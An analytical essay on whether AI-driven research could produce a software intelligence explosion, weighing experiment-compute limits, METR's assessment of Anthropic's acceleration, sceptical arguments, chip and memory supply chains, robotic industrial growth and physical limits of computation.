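The absolute growth is the problem for a software explosion, because if each new advance needs 2.5 times as much experiment compute as the last, a company with a fixed number of chips can test fewer and fewer advances. But experiments may have grown only because chips were available, in which case researchers could make do with smaller experiments. Data from the past decade can't separate these explanations, because the leading companies' compute grew throughout. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs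 Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also propose randomising compute budgets, which would test more directly whether advances need larger experiments.

### Can better judgement replace experiments?

AI researchers could also make better use of their chips by choosing better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI system under test decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, kept the same in every run, wrote and ran the programs. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 and up to 120 hours in total.

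Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent. The experts designed their experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the baseline. If that attempt used 40 hours of computing, an AI system that reached the same score in 20 hours would be twice as efficient.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

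This kind of gain matters more than adding researchers, because choosing experiments better has the same effect as more compute and so raises the cap on the pace of research. If σ is 0.71, making all of a company's experiments 2.3 times as productive would raise the cap from 5.7 to about 13 times today's pace.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking saves compute. They made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or its current experiment had finished. The model began to predict numerical results and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect. Efficiency rose with the amount of thinking across all four settings they tried, though.

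A perfect prediction would make an experiment unnecessary. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the runs. The best models closed about half of the gap between the error from guessing the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

Final scores have improved much more slowly than efficiency. Measured relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI systems are getting faster at matching an expert's result, but a software explosion would require them to keep improving well beyond that level.

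Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final AI submissions and found no newly invented component in any of them. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

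The tasks are easier than frontier research in other ways. Each has a clear score that takes only minutes to calculate, and someone else has already chosen the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model of self-sustaining acceleration. If AI directs all the experiments and the company spends nothing on human researchers, acceleration sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the benefit of better researchers. If people still account for a third of research spending, acceleration sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.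 Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations because the calculation assumes that efficiency improves as quickly in frontier research as on their tasks.

Forty hours on one H100 is at most 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about as much as the experiments behind RMSNorm used in 2019, and about 1/800 of what DeepSeek used for its mixture-of-experts design. TasteVal also scores each model at the size the researcher trained it. An AI system could therefore score very well even if it couldn't tell which of its improvements would still help in a model a thousand times larger.

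## Has computing held back research inside AI companies so far?

Each attempt in TasteVal ran on a single chip, far below the scale at which companies develop their best models. Evidence about research at full scale has to come from inside those companies. The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026.

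Anthropic gave the assessors scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, staff numbers and employees' use of AI, and about fifteen employees gave interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, and METR received no payment other than free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the assessors worked from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models.

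### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

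Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When the assessors included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations they considered. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the Anthropic-only figure would be the better guide to Anthropic's progress. Overall, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

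All these figures are for well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work could be slower. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, so the index is becoming less sensitive to further progress.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the two things an outsider would most want to see to judge whether hardware is holding research back.

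An earlier disagreement gives some reason to trust METR's reading, because in that case the evidence Anthropic withheld pointed to a larger speedup than its public version did. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the document's private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

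### Why does METR credit AI?

METR, which had Anthropic's figures, is confident that growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Larger training runs usually produce better models, but Anthropic's runs were already growing before October 2025, and growth at the same rate would only have sustained the existing rate of progress. Training compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster.

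That leaves better software, and METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

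METR found that AI systems couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration so far therefore comes largely from people who get more done with AI.

The assessors also looked for anything that might keep progress from accelerating further over the next year, such as a shortage of experiment compute, and found no significant bottleneck. This finding is less reassuring to people who worry about a fast takeoff, and less informative about progress on fixed hardware, than it may sound. A company that can buy more chips whenever it needs them has no bottleneck in the ordinary sense, but its progress may still depend on buying them.

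### Did research compute grow as well?

Tadepalli's main argument in his reply to METR is that ruling out training compute as a constraint doesn't rule out research compute, the chips used to test ideas. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas worth testing, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them.

Greenblatt's formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. If the company keeps the same chips, progress becomes 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. An extra chip also becomes 2.1 times as valuable, because there are more good ideas to test on it. If chips cost the same as before, the company should keep adding them until it has four times as many, when an extra chip is once again only just worth its price. Progress is then

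4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times as fast.

On a logarithmic scale, 55% of this gain comes from the more productive researchers and 45% from the additional chips. Tadepalli applies the same split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration (0.55 × 80%) to AI and 36% to research compute. The other 20% is still attributed to whatever other causes METR had in mind.

The split depends on a constant marginal cost of compute, where each additional chip costs the company as much as the last. This is probably false, as Tadepalli concedes. A company can buy more research chips, which may become more expensive as it buys more, or take them from training runs and paying customers. The more the marginal cost rises, the fewer chips the company adds and the larger the share of the acceleration that is due to AI. The table applies the same formula to a company whose researchers become ten times as productive.

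| Rise in marginal cost per doubling of research compute | Growth in research compute | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the acceleration, if 20% has other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10-fold | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5-fold | 3.1-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 2-fold | 2.3-fold | 77% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 81% | 64% |

According to Tadepalli, AI's share reaches 80% at the 2.5-fold rise. But that 80% is a share of what researchers and chips achieve together, so it matches METR's figure only if research compute was the other 20%.

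Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, lists two other ways to defend METR's figure. The first is that Anthropic might have been slow to move chips into research. But for AI's share to be 80%, the company would have had to make less than a third of the worthwhile adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a frontier company managed its compute so badly. The second is that the weight on labour might be much higher than 0.55, perhaps 0.9. Epoch AI estimates, however, that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute, which suggests a lower weight. If that weight were a third, AI's share would fall to about 27%.

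The interviews with Anthropic's staff also support Tadepalli. One researcher described people who "spam 10 ideas" to see which work, and another was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". But an important weakness of the reply is that it infers from incentives, not from Anthropic's figures, that research compute grew faster than before. The company certainly had room to expand. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the growth in total spending could still have gone to serving customers.

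Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effect of the extra chips because the chips were only worth buying once AI had arrived. In that case both shares could be right, because they measure different things. Without AI, Anthropic would have had little reason to expand research compute so quickly, and most of the acceleration would disappear. If Anthropic had AI but not the extra chips, progress in the example above would still be 2.1 times as fast, instead of 4 times. This second case matters more for a software explosion, where hardware is fixed.

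### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra explains that doubling overall progress requires researchers' contribution to more than double. Suppose that software and training compute each accounted for half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total requires software progress to triple. If software accounted for two thirds, its progress has to increase 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two- to threefold to allow for other causes.

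Researchers' labour is only one input to better software. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights, and compute stays on its earlier trend, a threefold speed-up requires nine times as much labour. Cotra's range therefore implies that AI makes researchers four to nine times as productive. She raises this to perhaps ten times because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

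Tadepalli's argument changes this estimate considerably. If research compute grew in proportion to AI's help, tripling researchers' productivity would be enough to triple the speed of software progress, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The same benchmark scores could result from a very large boost to each researcher's productivity with a modest increase in compute, or from a smaller boost with a large increase in compute.

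Code output doesn't settle which is right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated that the eightfold figure implies that coding tools alone more than doubled researchers' productivity. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his modelling.

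Employees' reports are also hard to interpret, partly because "four times as productive" can mean several things. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt applies the phrase only if Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but employees who each do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Someone who writes code ten times as fast but waits just as long for experiments has gained much less than that. Greenblatt considered a fourfold gain by this definition very unlikely at the time.

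Figures on how companies divide their chips would be more useful for judging whether hardware is the constraint than code output or employees' reports. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers three measurements, which are compute allocation, AI's share of research and the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic published a snapshot of all three and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. A snapshot can't settle Tadepalli's dispute with METR, which depends on how quickly research compute grew before and after October 2025. METR had also planned to check how compute was divided between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

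### The case against a self-sustaining acceleration

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is speeding up AI research and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but he doubts that this will become an explosion. He thinks an explosion would require that AI systems can keep improving themselves, that each generation brings larger gains than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that in hindsight progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

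Lambert's main objection is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An AI agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. The best researchers have to balance many such measures at once while making many ideas work together. Lambert thinks that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He expects AI systems to stop improving at research because the space of possible designs is too large and the goal too broad.

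Lambert also borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Each further advance becomes harder as scientists learn more about intelligence, much as the number of patents per thousand people peaked in the second half of the nineteenth century. Adding agents and compute would then lead to increasing repetition. If Lambert is right, more chips wouldn't fix the problem, because the company lacks judgement about how to use them.

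In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If it has a fifth of the necessary strength, a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and the total never exceeds 12.5%. With a tenth of the strength, the total is about 11%. AI would still be helping to improve itself, but the loop would add little to the improvement people had started.

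Naam gives several reasons why he thinks the loop is this weak. AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but this hasn't caused an intelligence explosion, and real research is harder than the benchmarks. Large gains on AI's headline measures bring much smaller practical gains. Keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources as ideas get harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also saw no sign of acceleration in the data.

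That last argument has held up poorly, at least for Anthropic. Naam published it in September 2026, before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone were compatible with it, since they could be read as showing unchanged progress apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading untenable and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Greenblatt, who takes the possibility of a software explosion seriously, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

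Naam's central claim, that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, is harder to test, because progress could double and then settle at its new pace even if he is right. METR measured how much progress had sped up, not how much further acceleration each new improvement would cause. But Naam's estimate is at the pessimistic end. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation from Anthropic's models put the loop at a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself, though they thought the productivity figure they used was probably too high. At that strength, a 10% improvement would grow to more than 20%. Naam himself says that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

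METR's data are weaker evidence against Lambert, who expected rapid progress on the kind of well-specified task that the index measures. His prediction is about whether those gains carry over to the broader work of designing models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on public models from late November, reports fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research, which are also becoming harder to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the AI submissions, which fits Lambert's view, though the human experts didn't invent any either.

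### Can research accelerate while chips are scarce?

In contrast to the sceptics, Cotra describes how the acceleration could compound, as faster progress produces better AI sooner and better AI speeds up researchers further. She says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She doesn't present this as a settled forecast, and it depends on compute as well as on AI.

Under Greenblatt's formula, if researchers became ten times as productive while research compute stayed on its earlier trend, software progress would be 3.5 times as fast. If the company could also increase its research compute tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast. The shortage of chips therefore reduces the potential speed by almost two thirds, but research still moves much faster than before. Compute can limit the pace without preventing acceleration, which matches the account of Anthropic's researchers,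 who say they want more compute but are making faster progress anyway.

If additional labour stopped helping, compute would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic's record doesn't yet show whether this will happen. Ten times the labour gives a 2.4-fold speed-up if σ is 0.71 and a 3.2-fold speed-up if σ is 1. Cotra's range for the software speed-up, about two- to threefold, is compatible with either. The two values of σ give very different speed-ups only with much more labour.

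The extrapolation holds only if σ is close to 1. In that case, with equal weights and compute on its earlier trend, each further doubling of software progress takes four times as much labour, even if ideas don't get harder to find. Researchers who are ten times as productive today would have to be 40 times as productive for the first doubling and 160 times for the second. If σ is 0.71, two doublings from today's speed-up of 2.4 would exceed the cap of 5.7, so no amount of labour could achieve them without more chips.

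Anthropic and its competitors are unlikely to run this test cleanly, because they keep buying hardware. If AI's contribution rises tenfold again and research compute rises with it, progress could accelerate whether or not labour can replace experiments. To tell whether it can, an outsider would need figures for research compute over time and a measure of progress that hasn't reached its maximum.

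## How quickly can the supply of AI hardware grow?

Companies like Anthropic can keep adding chips because manufacturers make more every year and each generation is better than the last. How much this could contribute to a takeoff depends on how long the takeoff lasts.

### How fast is compute growing?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the rate was about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. It estimates that the total stock of AI compute grew 3.3-fold a year between 2022 and the start of 2026.

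Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than the chips' raw computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold on a measure that also counts memory and communication between chips.

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as the supply of new chips. Developers can sustain this growth only by training for longer or by using a larger share of the world's chips. Suppose a company owns a tenth of all AI compute and grows its compute fivefold a year while the world total grows 2.5-fold. Its share would double every year, and in a little over three years it would own all the AI compute in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* predicts that the leading companies will face this limit within a few years, after which their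 compute could grow only about as fast as total production.

Total production grows because buyers spend more and because each dollar buys more computing. Epoch AI publishes quarterly figures that make it possible to separate the two:

| Growth in annual totals | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips, after inflation | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Performance per dollar | 1.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
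| Computing power sold | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

Most of the growth in 2024 came from higher spending, while slightly more than half of the growth in 2025 came from better performance per dollar. Performance per dollar improved by about 49% a year on average, but most of the gain came when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The same growth can also be split into more chips and better chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips must also grow about 1.6-fold a year. The balance varies from quarter to quarter. The total computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, as the number of chips rose 65% and the average chip became about 21% more powerful.

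Epoch AI puts the AI industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. If that grew 1.6-fold a year, it would pass $6 trillion in four years. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Fortune reported the same month that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

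Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The companies can borrow the difference for a while, and Epoch AI doesn't expect financing to be the immediate obstacle for Anthropic. But growth in spending will probably slow before the end of the decade unless AI greatly increases economic output.

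### From chip design to electricity

**Design.** Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in chip design, says that designing an advanced chip usually takes 18 to 24 months and that AI is reducing this to less than a year. OpenAI took nine months to get its Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from when the first team members were hired in mid-2024 to tape-out, which would put tape-out in late 2025. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and more in 2027. Even a very fast design therefore took more than a year to reach large-scale use.

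**Fabrication.** Nearly every advanced AI chip comes from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic die, the part that does the calculations, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. A customer with access to spare capacity could therefore get more chips in about four months. Building a new plant takes much longer. TSMC began work on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

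AI companies can avoid some of that wait by taking capacity from other industries. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production, and most of the rest went into products such as phones and computers. In principle, these designers could have obtained about eight times as many logic dies without a new plant. That capacity is getting harder to obtain. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that TSMC's most advanced capacity was tight.

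**Memory and packaging.** An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the logic. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, so almost none was left to divert from other buyers. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC relieved it by expanding its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later.

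Memory replaced packaging as the main shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three memory suppliers as effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Intel's chief executive warned that 2027 could be worse than 2026 (Fan, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*, 2026). Nvidia is paying for its suppliers of packaging, testing and other components to expand, but Uko's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (2026) reports that the extra capacity will arrive only in 2027 and 2028.

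**Data centres.** Companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about 2.1 years, and can do so while factories make the chips, so the two delays overlap. Local opposition could lengthen the process. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted.

**Electricity.** Each chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year, and chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year. These rates imply that the computing capacity of the largest site grows 3.2-fold a year, close to the doubling every seven months (3.3-fold a year) that Epoch AI measured. Electricity supply has evidently kept up at the sites that companies finished, but this is weak evidence about supply in general, because sites that never got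 a grid connection don't appear in the record.

| Step | Time with existing capacity | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Design | about 9–24 months for each new chip | rarely the main limit |
| Logic fabrication | 16 weeks before shipment | about 3½ years for TSMC's first Arizona plant |
| High-bandwidth memory | at least 8 weeks before shipment | shortage likely through 2027 |
| Packaging | 8 weeks before shipment | nearly fivefold growth took two years |
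| Data centre | none if space is available | about 2 years for a gigawatt site |
| Electricity | none if power is available | about 2 years at completed sites, longer where the grid is full |

Memory is the scarcest input now, while fabrication plants take the longest to build. Since a finished chip needs every component, doubling the supply of logic dies in 2027 would yield few additional chips without more memory.

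### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up this supply chain. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop is the fastest because its longest delay is usually a training run of about three months. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips for existing factories to make. Each round takes at least a year, with nine months or more of design followed by about four months of manufacturing. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which takes two to four years per round at today's construction speeds.

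There is already some evidence for the first two loops. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for a future TPU and sped up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. These gains are small, but the scheduling improvement worked immediately on chips that Google already owned.

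OpenAI says its models helped speed up the design of Jalapeño, although it also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between software and hardware teams. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found that the three main design-software companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all now sell AI agents for chip design. The companies disagree about what "autonomous" means, and the agents still depend on older tools to check their work.

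If AI doubled the pace at which chips improve, performance per chip would grow about 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold. If the number of chips kept growing at its present rate, the total computing power sold would then grow about fourfold a year instead of 2.5-fold. A sudden breakthrough could have a much larger effect because the stock of computing power is growing so fast. If the stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, the chips made that year have 1.5 times the computing power of all those that existed at the start. If factories switched to a design ten times as powerful, the stock would grow 16-fold instead. This assumes that the new chip needs no more memory or electricity than the old one, which is unlikely while memory is the main shortage.

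### Could robots build the factories?

The third loop leads to what William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), call an industrial explosion. Factories today need people to build and run them, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI does the planning and robots do the physical work, including making more robots, industry can expand without waiting for more workers.

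*The industrial explosion* describes three stages of industrial growth. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and robots and factories copy themselves about once a year. Finally, very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US industry data to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year.

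To double in a year, an automated economy that reinvests everything has to add equipment at an annual rate of about 69% of its existing stock, after replacing what wears out. It also has to make every essential part of itself. An average for US industry may hide the parts that are slowest to copy, such as the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip features, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. If robots can double the number of steelworks in a year but need three years to double the output of these machines, chip production will grow at the slower rate once the existing machines are fully used.

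Robots are also scarce. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. A shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. A thousandfold increase from today's output would take about 30 years at the average rate, or ten years if production doubled annually. Existing factories and AI-directed workers could shorten that time by making the first large batches of robots.

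*The industrial explosion* concludes that physical growth would start later than the intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly. It estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. I find its case for eventual rapid growth plausible, but robots are unlikely to increase chip supply much in the first year or two of a takeoff.

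### What would a slowdown in compute do?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what would happen if compute grew more slowly. They assume that METR's time horizon for AI tasks depends on effective training compute. They also assume that better algorithms come only from experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

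growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute,

with growth measured on a logarithmic scale. Here γ is the effect of effective compute on the horizon, and r is the return to research with experiment compute as the input. Their estimate of γ is 0.454, so doubling effective compute makes the horizon about 37% longer. With r at 0.95, a figure they cite for OpenAI, doubling physical compute also makes algorithms almost twice as efficient, and the horizon grows by about 85% in total.

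Under this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every 14. If the model also includes human researchers, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their results, the slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. The delay is seven years for AI that completes them 80% of the time. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

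In a test comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted across four orders of magnitude, but it levelled off slightly at the highest amounts of compute. If that levelling off is real, the delays would be longer.

The model's weaker assumption is that research labour contributes nothing to better algorithms, which rules out a software explosion. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence against this assumption, though Tadepalli's reply fits the model somewhat better. The forecast is therefore most useful as an estimate of what happens if AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips.

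### Months or years?

In a takeoff lasting six months, almost all the hardware would be chips that existed or were in production when it began. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the world's stock of AI chips would increase only about 1.6-fold in that time. A thousandfold rise in effective compute would therefore require software to become more than 600 times as efficient. New fabrication plants, power stations and local votes on data centres would come too late to have much effect.

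One company could still gain hardware faster than the world as a whole. If OpenAI had moved all the compute that served users in 2025 to research and development, it would have roughly doubled its research compute. A company with a tenth of the world's chips could increase its supply at most tenfold by acquiring the rest. For a takeoff of months, the important limits are how many chips are already installed, who controls them and how much research they can support.

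Over one to two years, memory and packaging matter more, and new chip designs can reach factories. Hardware growth also raises any cap on the pace of research. If σ is 0.71, two years of 2.5-fold annual growth would raise the cap from 5.7 to about 36 times today's pace.

Over three years, the same growth would multiply hardware almost 16-fold. A thousandfold rise in effective compute would then require software to improve only about 64-fold, or fourfold a year. Software has recently improved about threefold a year. A takeoff on this timescale could happen without a software explosion, but only if manufacturers end the memory shortage, open new fabrication plants on schedule and find enough electricity and money to keep expanding.

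## How far are today's chips and algorithms from their limits?

Physics limits how fast any machine can compute and how little energy ordinary computing can use. Today's kind of silicon chip will stop improving well before it reaches those limits. Algorithms presumably have limits too, but no formula gives them, so estimates of how much they can still improve are largely guesses.

### Four physical bounds

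The best-known bound concerns energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The laws of physics never merge two different states into one. When a computer resets a bit that could have been 0 or 1, the lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) puts the minimum at 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. Cooling the chip doesn't help if its surroundings stay warm. At 3 kelvin the minimum is a hundred times lower, but even a perfect refrigerator would use up the whole saving by pumping the heat back out.

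Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate turns two bits into one, so its inputs can't always be worked out from its output, while a NOT gate loses nothing. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only operations that lose no information, so in principle computing requires no minimum amount of energy.

It does have a maximum speed. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, derived it from the average energy E that a system contains, measured from its lowest possible energy. The system needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most

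2E/πħ operations per second,

or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule. The computer has to contain this energy but doesn't have to use it up. An older bound uses the spread of a system's energy instead of the average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, note that the two bounds coincide when the spread equals the average, and that some systems then reach the limit exactly.

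The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a bound on memory. A sphere of radius R that contains total energy E, including the energy equivalent of its mass, can store at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter within a radius of 5 centimetres, that is about 10^42 bits.

Finally, a signal needs at least 2R/c seconds to cross a computer of radius R, where c is the speed of light. This delay already matters to chip designers, because Nvidia's H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second and light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. Light would take about 42 milliseconds, or nearly 80 million H100 cycles, to cross a computer as wide as the Earth. A larger computer can do more work at once, but its distant parts can't exchange results as often, so size doesn't speed up a calculation whose steps have to happen in sequence.

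### The ultimate laptop

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applies these bounds to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. If all its mass were available as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, and the laptop could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors wouldn't change the total, because each processor would run proportionally slower. Lloyd estimated the laptop's memory at 2 × 10^31 bits, far below Bekenstein's bound, which only a black hole reaches.

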